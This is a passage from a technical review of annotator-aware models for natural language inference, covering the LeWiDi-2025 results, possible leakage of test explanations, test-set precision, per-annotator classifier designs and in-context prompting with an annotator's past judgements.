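| Opt-ICL | 0.270 | 60% | 0.119 | 1.2 |
| cklwanfifa | 0.271 | 59% | not entered | |
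| BoN Appetit | 0.272 | 59% | 0.228 | 2.3 |
| McMaster | 0.343 | 49% | 0.199 | 2.0 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 0.345 | 48% | 0.418 | 4.2 |
| Most frequent label | 0.345 | 48% | 0.362 | 3.6 |
| Random | 0.497 | | 0.367 | 3.7 |
| LPI-RIT | not entered | | 0.437 | 4.4 |
| aadisanghani | not entered | | 0.491 | 4.9 |

Leonardelli and colleagues ranked the systems with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems item by item and checks whether the differences consistently favour one. Systems shared a rank if the test found no significant difference between them and the best system in their group. On VariErr, twinhter came first alone, and the next four systems tied for second. The McMaster and NLP-ResTeam systems tied with the most-frequent-label baseline.

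Apart from twinhter, the best systems matched VariErr annotators about as often as another annotator would. A match rate of 58% to 64% corresponds to an error rate of 0.24 to 0.28, and the four systems in second place scored between 0.228 and 0.272. These systems had clearly learned something about the task, but their scores are not evidence that they had learned to tell the annotators apart.

The R2 results are more encouraging. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa both prompted language models with an annotator's earlier answers, and on average their predictions were closer to that annotator's answers than the two most similar annotators' answers were to each other. This is consistent with R2's annotators using the scale very differently, since a model can learn those differences from a few examples.

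Opt-ICL won Task B over all four datasets, followed by DeMeVa and then twinhter, which did much worse on the irony and sarcasm datasets. Those datasets have hundreds of annotators and no explanations. The organisers concluded that the best systems all used some information about the annotators, that small fine-tuned models could beat large language models on the smaller datasets, and that explanations consistently improved performance on VariErr and R2. They left open how best to score judgements on a scale and how useful it is to model individual annotators.

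### What the winning system was given

The conclusion about explanations depends heavily on twinhter, the system that Nguyen and Dang (2025) describe in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*. It is a small BERT-type model that makes a separate prediction for each item-annotator pair. It combines the text with features such as the annotator's age and nationality. For VariErr and R2, the text is the two sentences followed by the annotator's own explanation for that item.

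Using annotators' explanations as input is fine in training, but at test time it would change the task completely, because people write an explanation to justify a label they have already chosen. In one VariErr item, the premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis is that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows that history repeats itself. One annotator explained, "The context doesn't specify what shows that history repeats itself." Anyone who knows the task can tell from this explanation that the label is neutral, without seeing the premise or knowing who wrote the explanation.

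Neither paper states that the test explanations were available, but the evidence strongly suggests they were. Nguyen and Dang describe one input format for each dataset, with no exception for test items and no substitute for a missing explanation. Leonardelli and colleagues write that they withheld the test labels but don't mention withholding the explanations, which are in a separate field of the data.

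The scores also suggest that the input contained phrases like "doesn't specify". Nguyen and Dang tried a much simpler method on the same inputs. It counts words, giving rare ones more weight, and trains a set of decision trees for each annotator. Its error rate on VariErr was 0.24, about the same as that of DeMeVa's large language models. Word counts ignore word order and are a poor way to tell whether one sentence follows from another, so this result would be surprising if the input were only the premise and the hypothesis.

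Explanations of an annotator's past judgements have a much smaller effect. When *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* added them to the examples in its prompts, the error rate on VariErr changed by at most 0.03 in either direction, and the distance on R2 fell by at most 0.02. Opt-ICL also used explanations only from past examples. The organisers' general conclusion that explanations help therefore covers two very different uses of them.

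If twinhter did have the test explanations, its score of 0.12 on VariErr (against 0.34 for the baseline) measures how well a model can infer a label from the annotator's explanation. That ability could help find labels that don't match their explanations. But the score doesn't show how well a model can predict someone's answer on a new item, because no explanation exists until that person has judged it. It also shouldn't be a target for systems that see only the sentences.

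Nguyen and Dang did not test their model with the explanations removed and everything else unchanged, which would settle how much the explanations contributed. Their comparison model without annotator information still received explanations, from all the annotators at once, and they scored it only on soft labels. A second useful test would give the model the explanation but neither of the sentences.

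Other very high scores on VariErr need the same check. Sarumi and colleagues (2026) report that two systems that also write explanations reproduced 92% of the annotators' answers exactly. But the annotators upheld only about 89% of their own labels, so the systems would have had to predict some of their mistakes too, and that is hard to learn from 500 items.

One of these two systems trains its explanation writer separately from its classifier, so learning to write explanations can't have improved the classifier's labels. A stronger language model may account for some of the gain over earlier work. However, the explanation writer's training prompts contain the annotator's true labels, and the paper reports no test showing that the system does equally well without them.

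### Rankings that change with the measure

Even without leaked information, the best model under one measure may not be the best under another. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five ways of representing an annotator in otherwise identical models: an annotator number, a demographic profile, a "composite" built from the items the person had given each label, and the composite combined with either the number or the profile.

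On R2, the composite with the profile had the best distance, 0.29, and the composite alone came second with 0.31. But the composite alone had the best F1, 16.5, and the composite with the profile came third with 11.3. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels the model finds.

These measures disagree because F1, like kappa, gives no credit for near misses. Suppose one model is exactly right half the time and six points off otherwise. It has an accuracy of 50% and a distance of 0.3, while a model that is always one point off has an accuracy of zero and a distance of 0.1. For R2, distance is usually the better choice, because an annotator who answers 4 today might well answer 5 tomorrow.

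VariErr provides much weaker evidence that rankings change. All five models had the same official error rate, 0.350, which is close to the score for always answering neutral. Four also had the same F1, 70.5, and the fifth had 69.5. The only clear order came from a measure of how well the models' probabilities separate chosen labels from rejected ones, which put the demographic profile first at 90.1 and the others between 87.8 and 88.9.

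The F1 scores are hard to interpret. A model that always predicts neutral would have an average F1 of only about 23 over the three labels. The paper's development results also list 0.705 and 0.695 as error rates for the same models, so at least one of the tables may be mislabelled. A mislabelled table would also affect later work, because Sarumi and colleagues use the 70.5 as the baseline for their 2026 systems.

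The comparison of the five models comes from 50 test items per dataset, and the paper has no significance tests. A ranking does depend on the measure, but a difference as small as 0.29 versus 0.31 could easily reverse with another 50 items.

### How much a small test set can show

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent judgements is √(p(1 − p)/n). Chen and colleagues' best model predicted 63.8% of the labels correctly on their VariErr test set, which has 400 judgements. The standard error is therefore 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 69%.

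This model is clearly better than always answering neutral, if neutral is about as common in the test set as in the whole dataset. But the interval covers nearly all of the 58% to 64% range for using another annotator's label as the prediction, so we can't tell whether the model does better than that.

The true standard error is probably larger than 2.4 points, because the 400 judgements come from only 100 items and a model that misunderstands a sentence pair is likely to be wrong about several annotators at once. With four judgements per item, a correlation of ρ between the model's errors on the same item multiplies the variance by 1 + 3ρ. If ρ is 0.2, the standard error rises to 3.0 points. If the model were always right or wrong about all four annotators together, it would be 4.8 points, as with 100 independent judgements. Each annotator's result also rests on only 100 judgements, so a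 five-point gap between two annotators is weak evidence of a real difference.

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard cases. The difference in their scores then depends only on the judgements that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Chen and colleagues' two best methods on VariErr scored 63.8% and 62.7%, a difference of about four judgements out of 400. If exactly one of the two methods was right on 40 judgements, 22 for one method and 18 for the other, the one-point difference would have a standard error of 1.6 points.

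The LeWiDi test set is half the size, with 199 labels. At an accuracy of 66%, the standard error is at least 3.4 points, and up to 6.7 if the predictions for each item are all right or all wrong. This is why DeMeVa and Opt-ICL could tie on VariErr even though their approximate accuracies were six points apart. twinhter's lead of about 15 points is too large to be due to chance.

Narrowing the confidence interval to two points either side would take about 2,200 independent judgements, more than the 1,855 usable ones in all of VariErr. Researchers could get close with cross-validation, dividing the 500 items into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until every item had been tested. The standard error would then be about 1.1 points, before allowing for correlation between judgements of the same item. Training five models instead of one adds little time when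 each takes only minutes or hours, and it would show much more reliably whether giving a model the annotator's identity improves its predictions.

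## Classifiers that take the annotator into account

### Shifting a person's label preferences

A text classifier usually has an encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns the premise and hypothesis into a vector, and a smaller head, which turns that vector into one score per label. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Annotator-aware classifiers differ in where they add information about the annotator and how much of the calculation depends on it.

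The smallest change is to add a few fixed numbers to the scores. Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, gave each annotator one number per label:

p(y | x, a) = softmax(h(x) + ρ_a)

Here h(x) contains the shared scores for item x, and ρ_a contains annotator a's three adjustments, which statisticians call random intercepts. They serve the same purpose as the standing tendency ρ_i in Chew and colleagues' models of VariErr.

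| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores | 1.0 | 0.8 | -1.0 |
| Shared probabilities | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| One annotator's adjustments | -0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Adjusted scores | 0.5 | 1.2 | -1.0 |
| Adjusted probabilities | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The shared model predicts entailment, but the prediction for this annotator is neutral. If the shared score for entailment had been 3.0, entailment would still have been well ahead after the same adjustments.

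An intercept can represent the personal thresholds that may explain disagreements like the one about Sir James's nod. If Cleo's threshold is higher than Ana's, Cleo's entailment score is lower than Ana's by the same amount on every item.

Intercepts need little data, partly because Gantt and colleagues assume that each ρ_a is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimate the curve's spread from everyone's labels. If someone has labelled five items, all as neutral, the best-fitting adjustment for neutral would be infinite without this assumption. The bell curve keeps the adjustment modest until more labels support a larger one.

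In VariErr, annotator intercepts would probably change few predictions. Annotators 2 and 3 differ most in how often they use neutral. By Hong and colleagues' percentages, annotator 2 chose neutral 2.8 times as often as entailment, and annotator 3 chose it 1.4 times as often. That corresponds to a difference of about 0.7 in score, or somewhat more if the text is informative. So between entailment and neutral, a model with only intercepts would predict different labels for these two people only when the shared model gives each label between roughly 42% and 58%.

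### Changing how a person weighs the text

Intercepts can't represent a habit that depends on the sentence. Suppose two items have the shared scores in the table, and the only relevant difference is that the second hypothesis adds a small detail that most people ignore. With intercepts alone, the model would predict the same label from Cleo for both. But if the encoder represents added details and Cleo's own weight for them raises her neutral score by 0.5, the model predicts entailment for the first item (1.0 against 0.8) and neutral for the second (1.3 against 1.0).

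Random slopes allow this by giving each annotator a complete head of their own:

p(y | x, a) = softmax(h_a(x))

Gantt and colleagues again assume that annotators' weights follow a bell curve, this time centred on the weights of a shared head, so an annotator's weights move away from the shared ones only as far as the labels justify. But they have many more weights to estimate, about 99,000 per person, because each head passes 768 numbers from the encoder through a hidden layer of 128.

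They compared both designs with a fixed model, which ignores the annotator, on two NLI datasets. MegaVeridicality has 3,938 pairs with the usual three labels from 507 annotators. MegaNegRaising has 7,936 pairs with slider ratings from 1,108 annotators. Ten people judged each pair, so annotators averaged 78 judgements each in the first dataset and 72 in the second. The sentences deliberately have little content. For one pair, annotators judged whether "Someone knew that something happened" implies "That thing happened". Other pairs replace "knew" with "thought" or change the grammar.

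For sliders, each annotator gets two numbers. One shifts their ratings up or down, and the other describes whether they tend to drag the slider to the ends.

The researchers scored each model relative to two reference points:

score = (model − baseline) / (best fixed − baseline)

The baseline gives every pair the most common label or the average rating in the whole dataset. "Best fixed" gives each pair its own most common label or average rating, which is the best a model can do without knowing who is answering. The underlying measures are accuracy for labels and rank correlation for slider ratings.

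| Test data | Labels: fixed | Labels: intercepts | Labels: slopes | Sliders: fixed | Sliders: intercepts | Sliders: slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random judgements | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.35 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| New verbs | 0.92 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| New grammatical structures | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| New annotators | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

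The rows for new verbs and new structures are the most relevant to predicting labels on new items, because their test pairs don't appear in training. Intercepts beat the fixed model in both, with scores above 1. A model can't score above 1 just by getting better at inference, so these scores are direct evidence that it learned something about individual annotators.

Most of the benefit is on the sliders, where people differ a lot in how they use the scale. R2's annotators differ a lot in this way too, so intercepts will probably help much more there than on VariErr.

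The slope models did no better than the intercept models, and they did much worse on labels for new grammatical structures. Gantt and colleagues conclude that annotators differ in how they use the response scale rather than in how they interpret the sentences. This may be right for their data, but the result is weak evidence about NLI in general. Sentences in which "something happened" leave little room for differences in interpretation, such as whether 40,000 people counts as many. About 60 training judgements per person may also be too few to find a stable difference among 99,000 weights, even with the bell curve. The researchers add that their encoder may not have extracted the features on which people's interpretations differ.

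The advantage mostly disappears with new annotators, because the model has no estimates for them and has to use the average of the bell curve. For intercepts, this is roughly the same as the fixed model. The model with slopes ends up with a head built from everyone's average weights, which no annotator in the training data had, and it performed badly.

### One output head per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, also gave each annotator a head, but a simpler one with nothing pulling it towards the others. If the encoder produces a vector h(x), the prediction for annotator a is

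p(y | x, a) = softmax(W_a h(x) + b_a)

All annotators share the encoder, but each has their own output, as in Guan and colleagues' network for eye doctors. Here, the output for annotator a has weights W_a and constants b_a.

The researchers compared this "multi-task" design with an ensemble, which has a separate model for each annotator, and a multi-label version, in which a single layer produces one yes-or-no answer per annotator. The data were 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with an average of 4,807 labels per person.

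| Design | F1 on individual labels | F1 on the majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | not tested | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 60.9 | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 60.7 | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 63.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Sharing an encoder is clearly better than training separate models, and about seven times as fast. But the individual-label column has no score for a model without annotator information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 63.2 comes from that information. Using the majority-label model's prediction for every annotator would have been an easy way to get such a score.

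The heads did worse when labels were scarce. On Reddit posts labelled for six emotions, the multi-task model beat the majority-label model on only two. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges across repeated runs overlapped a lot.

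No VariErr annotator provided close to 1,000 labels. With three classes and a BERT-sized encoder, each annotator's head must learn 2,307 weights from the 264 to 361 items that each person labelled in the usual training sets. Sharing the encoder reduces this problem because it can learn from everyone's labels which features matter for inference, but each person's own weights are still learned from a few hundred examples.

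Later results for this design are mixed. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes a multi-task model of individual annotators that did no better than ordinary BERT on four datasets. The competition measured overall disagreement, so this doesn't settle how well the model predicted individuals. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group instead of each person. On subjective tasks, this beat both majority-label models and models of individuals. Grouping makes sense for a large crowd in which each person labelled little. Four people are too few to benefit much from it, but two very similar annotators could share a head.

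### A learned vector for each annotator

An alternative to separate heads is to describe the annotator with a vector and feed it into one shared model. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, tried two such vectors. The annotator embedding E_a is a list of 768 numbers that the model learns for each person. The annotation embedding E_n starts from a learned vector for each label and averages these over the labels that the person gave to other items. Both go in at the bottom of the model, at the position whose final state the classifier uses for its prediction:

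E = E_CLS + α_a E_a + α_n E_n

E_CLS is the usual input at that position. The weights α_a and α_n depend on the sentence because each measures how well a transformed version of the sentence matches a transformed version of the annotator's vector. All the later layers can then combine information about the annotator with the text. Like random slopes, this design can represent habits that depend on the sentence, but it uses far fewer numbers per person than the slopes of Gantt and colleagues.

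The annotation embedding is an average of label vectors, so it encodes only the proportions in which the person used each label, not which items they gave those labels to.

(There is also a trap in how Deng and colleagues compute it. In training, they leave out the current item's label. If Cleo has 100 entailment and 100 neutral labels, the average covers 99 of one and 100 of the other, and whichever is short is the right answer. A model could learn to exploit this in training, and it would be no help in the test, where the average covers all of Cleo's training labels. Using all of those labels in training as well would remove the problem.)

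One of their eight datasets, CommitmentBank, is about inference. In it, 496 people judged whether a speaker is committed to something they mention, on a seven-point scale from -3 (contradiction) to 3 (entailment). In one item, Meg thinks that people would have given her an address if she'd told them Carolyn had borrowed a book from Clare. Eight people judged whether it follows that Carolyn had borrowed one, and they answered 3, 3, 3, 2, 0, -3, -3 and -3.

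| Input to BERT (base size) | Accuracy, known annotators | Accuracy, new annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Text with the annotator's number written in front | 40.8% | 40.5% |
| Text and annotation embedding | 44.0% | 40.8% |
| Text and annotator embedding | 44.2% | 40.3% |
| Text and both embeddings | 44.4% | 40.3% |

The gain of about 3.5 points is modest but fairly consistent. A similar or smaller gain appeared with four of the five other encoders, all but RoBERTa-large. The gain is also notable given that each person had only about 16 training judgements. Most of it came from the annotation embedding alone, which suggests that the model mainly learned how often each person uses each answer. This fits the results for random intercepts.

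Deng and colleagues split each annotator's judgements between training and test, so most test pairs had probably appeared in training with other annotators' labels. That makes the task easier than predicting labels on VariErr's test items, none of which appear in training.

On their three datasets with six or fewer annotators, the embeddings mostly brought little or no gain. On one, about pejorative words, adding the annotator embedding lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 71.5% to 62.3%. The embeddings may therefore not help much on VariErr, but the number of annotators may not be the reason for the poor results. The three people who judged pejorative words disagreed on only 8% of the items, and in another of these datasets people disagreed on just 4 items out of about 5,600. Where nearly everyone agrees, the annotator's identity can only add noise to the predictions. The VariErr annotators,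 by contrast, disagreed on more than half of their items.

### Demographic profiles

A model can also receive a description of the annotator, such as their age and nationality. If it learned how such traits relate to labels, it could in principle make predictions for new people. Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues (2025), in *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, gave RoBERTa eight learned numbers for each demographic trait and joined these to the vector for the text. The table shows their results on VariErr and R2; lower scores are better.

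| Model | VariErr error rate | R2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 0.340 | 0.360 |
| RoBERTa without demographics | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| All demographic traits | 0.340 | 0.200 |
| Age only | 0.335 | 0.190 |
| Gender only | 0.333 | 0.188 |
| Education only | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| Nationality only | 0.380 | 0.270 |

On VariErr, adding all the traits lowered the error rate by 0.01, or only a few of the 199 test labels. The resulting error rate was the same as that of always giving the most frequent answer.

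On R2 the improvement is large, with the average error falling from 3.8 points to 2.0. Most of it can't come from demographics, because the model that received only education already reached 2.5 points, and education doesn't distinguish the four R2 annotators, who were all master's students. The R2 system differed from the plain one in at least one other way, a second encoder designed to compare the meanings of sentences. For both datasets, the system also predicted all four annotators' answers at once, with a separate output for each, and these outputs can learn each person's typical score without demographic input.

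In VariErr, nationality and education divide the annotators in the same way, because the only German is also the only postdoc. A model should therefore do equally well with either. But the two error rates differ by 0.02, so differences of this size are evidently noise, and the supposed benefit of demographics on this dataset is only half as large.

With four annotators, no analysis can separate the effect of demographics from that of identity. Each VariErr annotator has a unique profile, so giving a model the profile is equivalent to giving it the annotator's name. If annotator 2 labels differently from the others, it may be because he is German, a postdoc or the oldest, or for some unrelated reason. More items wouldn't solve this; it would take several people who share each trait and differ in the others, and new people to test the predictions on.

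This also explains why, as Leonardelli and colleagues report, twinhter benefited more from annotator metadata on the competition datasets with few annotators. If the profile helps by identifying the annotator, it should help less when there are hundreds of annotators, because many of them have similar profiles. The McMaster team's conclusion that nationality and ethnicity matter most comes mainly from the irony dataset, which has 506 annotators from dozens of countries. Even there, adding nationality alone only reduced the error rate from 0.318 to 0.307.

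### A combined classifier for VariErr

The most recent classifier for VariErr uses both a learned vector and a profile. Sarumi and colleagues (2026) encode the text with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and join three vectors:

z = [h; u_a; m_a]

Here h represents the premise and hypothesis, u_a is a learned vector of 64 numbers for annotator a, and m_a represents the annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. A head turns z into a separate yes or no for each label, so the model can predict more than one label for an annotator.

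If the head is a single linear layer, the scores are W_h h + W_u u_a + W_m m_a plus a constant. W_u u_a and W_m m_a don't depend on the text, so they shift the annotator's scores by a fixed amount. The model is then no more flexible than one with an intercept for each annotator's score on each label, however long u_a is. To learn that Cleo reacts to added details, it would need at least one hidden layer after the vectors are joined. With only four annotators, the profile adds nothing that u_a couldn't encode.

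Sarumi and colleagues report an average F1 over the three labels of 92.3 with one way of generating explanations and 93.9 with the other. They compare these scores with the 70.5 that their 2025 system scored with a demographic profile. That figure is doubtful, as the previous section explained, and the systems also use different encoders. The earlier one computed its sentence vectors in advance with a much smaller model, while the new one trains DeBERTa on the task. The comparison therefore can't show how much the annotator's vector contributed.

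This comparison also can't show that explanations improve label prediction, although the paper concludes that they do, because the classifier learns nothing from the explanations in either version. The gap between 92.3 and 93.9 presumably comes from separate training runs. For annotator 2, 97.1% of answers matched exactly in one version and 92.0% in the other, a difference of two or three labels.

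Knowing the annotator couldn't by itself explain such a result. A model that always picked the group's most common label would be right at most 86% of the time on VariErr, and plain RoBERTa is right about 48% of the time. To reach 92%, a classifier would have to predict the group's label almost perfectly and also predict who disagrees with it on most of the split items. Training the same classifier without u_a and m_a would show how much they contribute. Until someone does this, the result is poor evidence for any particular way of representing annotators.

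### More labels and less consistent people

*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) tested heads and embeddings on another task where people often disagree. Annotators read two neighbouring passages and chose a connecting word, such as "because", which showed how they thought the passages were related. In one example, the first passage states that the planet has no room for two factions that both want to rule it, and the second that one "must" give way. The relation depends on whether "must" expresses an obligation or something inevitable.

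The data came from 164 crowd workers, with about ten labeling each item. Each worker provided about 320 training labels on average, close to the number per person in VariErr. The researchers grouped the relations into either 5 broad or 17 narrower classes and used RoBERTa as the encoder throughout. The "distance" columns show how far each model's probabilities were from the workers' label distribution, so lower is better.

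| Model | Accuracy on individual labels, 5 classes | Accuracy, 17 classes | Distance, 5 classes | Distance, 17 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.748 | 0.371 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.118 | 0.269 |
| One head per worker | 0.34 | 0.10 | | |
| Worker and label embeddings | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.123 | 0.450 |

Yung and colleagues conclude that existing annotator-specific models do poorly on this task unless the classes are broad, and that models of label distributions are more stable. This is true of the separate heads, which did worse in both settings than models that ignored the worker, and of the embeddings when they predict the overall distribution. But for predicting individual workers' labels, embeddings had the highest accuracy even with 17 classes, at 0.44 compared with 0.29.

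The 0.84 score needs confirmation. It is 38 points above the best model without worker information, while Deng and colleagues gained at most about 21 points with the same design. The score also hardly depended on the amount of training data per worker. Workers with an average of 93 training labels were as predictable as workers with an average of 540. One possible cause to rule out is leakage through the annotation embedding, since leaving out the current label at test time would give away the answer.

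With 17 classes, accuracy was 0.25 for the workers who agreed least with the majority and 0.44 for those who agreed most. So the embeddings worked worst for the workers whose labels a majority model also gets wrong, and for whom an individual model would be most useful.

Some of these workers had no consistent habit for the model to learn. The model did well on one worker who often chose comparisons and another who often chose causes. It did badly on two who often answered "no relation", apparently because they used this answer when a passage was hard. To predict that answer, a model would need information about what each worker finds difficult, which may change from day to day.

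An NLI annotator could also use "neutral" to skip hard items. VariErr's annotators had less reason to do this because they could answer "I don't know". In datasets without that option, some of a person's neutral labels may have been given for this reason.

Yung and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind 300 labels from three workers. In 35% of cases the worker agreed with at least one of the others, and in 31% the relation was truly ambiguous. They attributed 15% to difficult sentences or subtle cues, 11% to errors and 8% to the design of the task. Even genuine ambiguity helps an annotator-specific model only if the annotator resolves it the same way each time.

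### Choosing a design

The designs differ enormously in how much they have to learn about each person. The counts below assume three labels and a base-sized encoder.

| Design | Numbers to learn per annotator | What can differ between people |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts | 3 | overall preference for each label |
| Vector joined to the text vector | 64 | the same, or more if a hidden layer follows |
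| Vector added to the encoder's input | 768 | preferences that depend on the text |
| Own linear head | 2,307 | the weight given to each feature of the text |
| Own head with a hidden layer | about 99,000 | combinations of features as well |
| Own model | about 110 million | everything, including what the encoder extracts |

For VariErr, intercepts are a sensible starting point because they take almost no extra compute and any gain is easy to interpret. A researcher can then add a learned vector for each annotator that interacts with the text, and check by cross-validation whether it improves prediction. If it does, that would be evidence that annotators differ in how they read the text, not only in which labels they prefer. Gantt and colleagues looked for such evidence and didn't find it. For R2, a shift and a measure of spread for each person should capture much of the difference between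 annotators.

Separate heads are worth trying when each person has labelled a thousand items or more. In a large crowd where people labelled a few dozen items each, it is safer to use intercepts or annotation embeddings, or to group similar annotators. Demographic profiles make sense only with many annotators, and mainly for predicting how people who haven't labelled anything would label. There is no good evidence yet that they work for this in NLI.

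A model trained on label distributions is the better choice if the aim is only to predict how a group of annotators will split, or if nobody recorded who gave which label. It is simpler, and when there were many classes in Yung and colleagues' experiments, it was much more accurate than averaging the predictions for individual annotators.

Every design here except the profile needs some labels from a new annotator first. Even estimating an intercept takes more than a few labels. After 100 labels, the standard error of a person's share of neutral answers is still about 5 percentage points, while none of the four VariErr annotators is more than 9 points from the group's average.

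## Prompting a language model with an annotator's past judgements

A classifier has to learn about each annotator in training. A large language model can instead take a prompt containing some of an annotator's earlier judgements, followed by a new item, and generate a label for that item. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same, so adding an annotator only takes a new prompt.

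### What goes into the prompt

The prompt can contain past items with the labels the person gave them, a written profile of the person's habits, or both. Here is a constructed prompt with both, for an item from VariErr:

```
Predict how Cleo will label the new sentence pair.

Profile: Cleo checks small details and often answers neutral.
She rarely accepts a conclusion that is only likely.

Cleo's earlier judgements:

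Premise: The shop rents out bicycles in summer.
Hypothesis: The shop rents out bicycles all summer.
Label: neutral
Explanation: It could close for part of the summer.

Premise: The committee rejected the plan.
Hypothesis: The committee approved the plan.
Label: contradiction
Explanation: Rejecting is the opposite of approving.

New sentence pair:

Premise: yeah i can believe that
Hypothesis: I agree with what you said.
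```

The first example shows a habit that may carry over, since someone who distinguishes "in summer" from "all summer" may also distinguish finding a claim believable from agreeing with it. The second example contains almost no information about Cleo, because nearly everyone would answer contradiction. It only shows the model the task and how to answer. VariErr's annotators often all agreed, so a random selection of examples will include many like the second.

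### Choosing ten examples

*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* gave three models (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) ten of an annotator's training judgements in each prompt and compared two ways of choosing those judgements.

One way was to choose items similar to the new one. The team turned each item into a vector and picked examples one at a time, each time taking the item x with the highest value of

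0.7 × s(q, x) − 0.3 × max s(x, x′)

Here s is the similarity between two items, q is the new item, and x′ ranges over the examples already chosen. The second term lowers the value of near-duplicates of those examples. If one candidate has a similarity of 0.8 to the new item but 0.9 to an example already in the prompt, its value is 0.29. A candidate with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a value of 0.40, so it is the better choice.

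The other way was to match the person's mix of labels. By Hong and colleagues' percentages, annotator 2's prompt would have about two entailment, six neutral and two contradiction examples, and annotator 3's would have three, four and three. These two annotators differ the most in their use of neutral, but their prompts would differ in only two of the ten labels. With ten examples drawn at random, chance could easily hide or reverse that difference.

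The team expected the label-based choice to work better, because similar items often share only a topic. The item about newspaper preprints, for example, resembles other items about prices, but annotators disagreed about it for other reasons.

| Model | VariErr error rate, similar items | VariErr error rate, matched labels | R2 distance, similar items | R2 distance, matched labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
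| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, with explanations | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, with explanations | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with explanations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On VariErr, matching labels did better in three comparisons and worse in two. The largest difference, 0.02, amounts to about six of the 199 test labels, so neither method was clearly better. Llama with matched labels and no explanations had the lowest error rate, 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%. On R2, similar items did as well as matching labels or slightly better in every comparison, contrary to what the team expected.

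Leonardelli and colleagues describe the label-based choice as better for multi-label datasets. Their claim holds for VariErr's soft labels, where the label-based choice did better in five of the six comparisons, but it hardly holds for individual annotators' labels.

The team also read the models' predictions on the development data. In R2, annotator 3 often gives a score of 0 to unrelated questions that others score negatively. The models reproduced this pattern, and never predicted 0 for annotators 1 and 2, who rarely use it. They were worse at predicting disagreement, and often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked easy but on which the annotators had disagreed.

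### Training a model to use the examples

Opt-ICL, Sorensen and Choi's entry in the competition, combines prompting with training that changes the model's weights. It starts from a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The first stage trains the model on more than 40 datasets that involve human disagreement or other uncertainty. Each training text describes a task and lists inputs with their answers in random order, and the model learns only from its errors in predicting the answers. This stage is meant to make the model better at picking up a pattern from examples.

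The second stage does the same with the competition data, using texts that each contain about 30 VariErr judgements or 20 R2 scores from a single annotator. To predict a new label, Sorensen and Choi fill a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) with randomly chosen judgements by that annotator, including the explanations. On average, 29 judgements fit for VariErr and 35 for R2. They then calculate the model's probability for every possible answer. For VariErr they submit the most probable answer, and for R2 the median of the predicted scores.

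They also tested the system with parts removed:

| Version | VariErr error rate | R2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.270 | 0.119 |
| No demographic details | 0.268 | 0.122 |
| One example per prompt | 0.321 | 0.216 |
| No training on the competition data | 0.257 | 0.123 |
| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.247 | 0.120 |
| No added training | 0.243 | 0.129 |
| No added training, 1 billion parameters | 0.429 | 0.308 |
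| No added training, 4 billion parameters | 0.314 | 0.174 |
| No added training, 27 billion parameters | 0.246 | 0.120 |

Neither stage of training made a significant difference on VariErr or R2, and the model without any added training had the lowest VariErr error rate in the table. The second stage helped on the larger irony and sarcasm datasets, and the first helped on irony. On the two datasets with four annotators, however, nearly all of the performance came from the prompt.

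With one example instead of many, accuracy on VariErr fell by about eight percentage points, and the average error on R2 rose from 1.2 to 2.2 points. The R2 prompt still contained the annotator's ID number, and the model had trained on that person's scores. It could have linked the number to the person's habits, but evidently did so poorly. Sorensen and Choi mistakenly left ID numbers out of the VariErr prompts. The demographic details could still have identified the annotator there, but removing them made no difference.

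The 29 examples give the model much more information about the task than one example does, including how these annotators in general use "neutral", so the model may not be learning about the person. Model size mattered even more on VariErr, where going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy by about 11 points, although both models had the same kind of information about the annotators.

### Examples or a written profile

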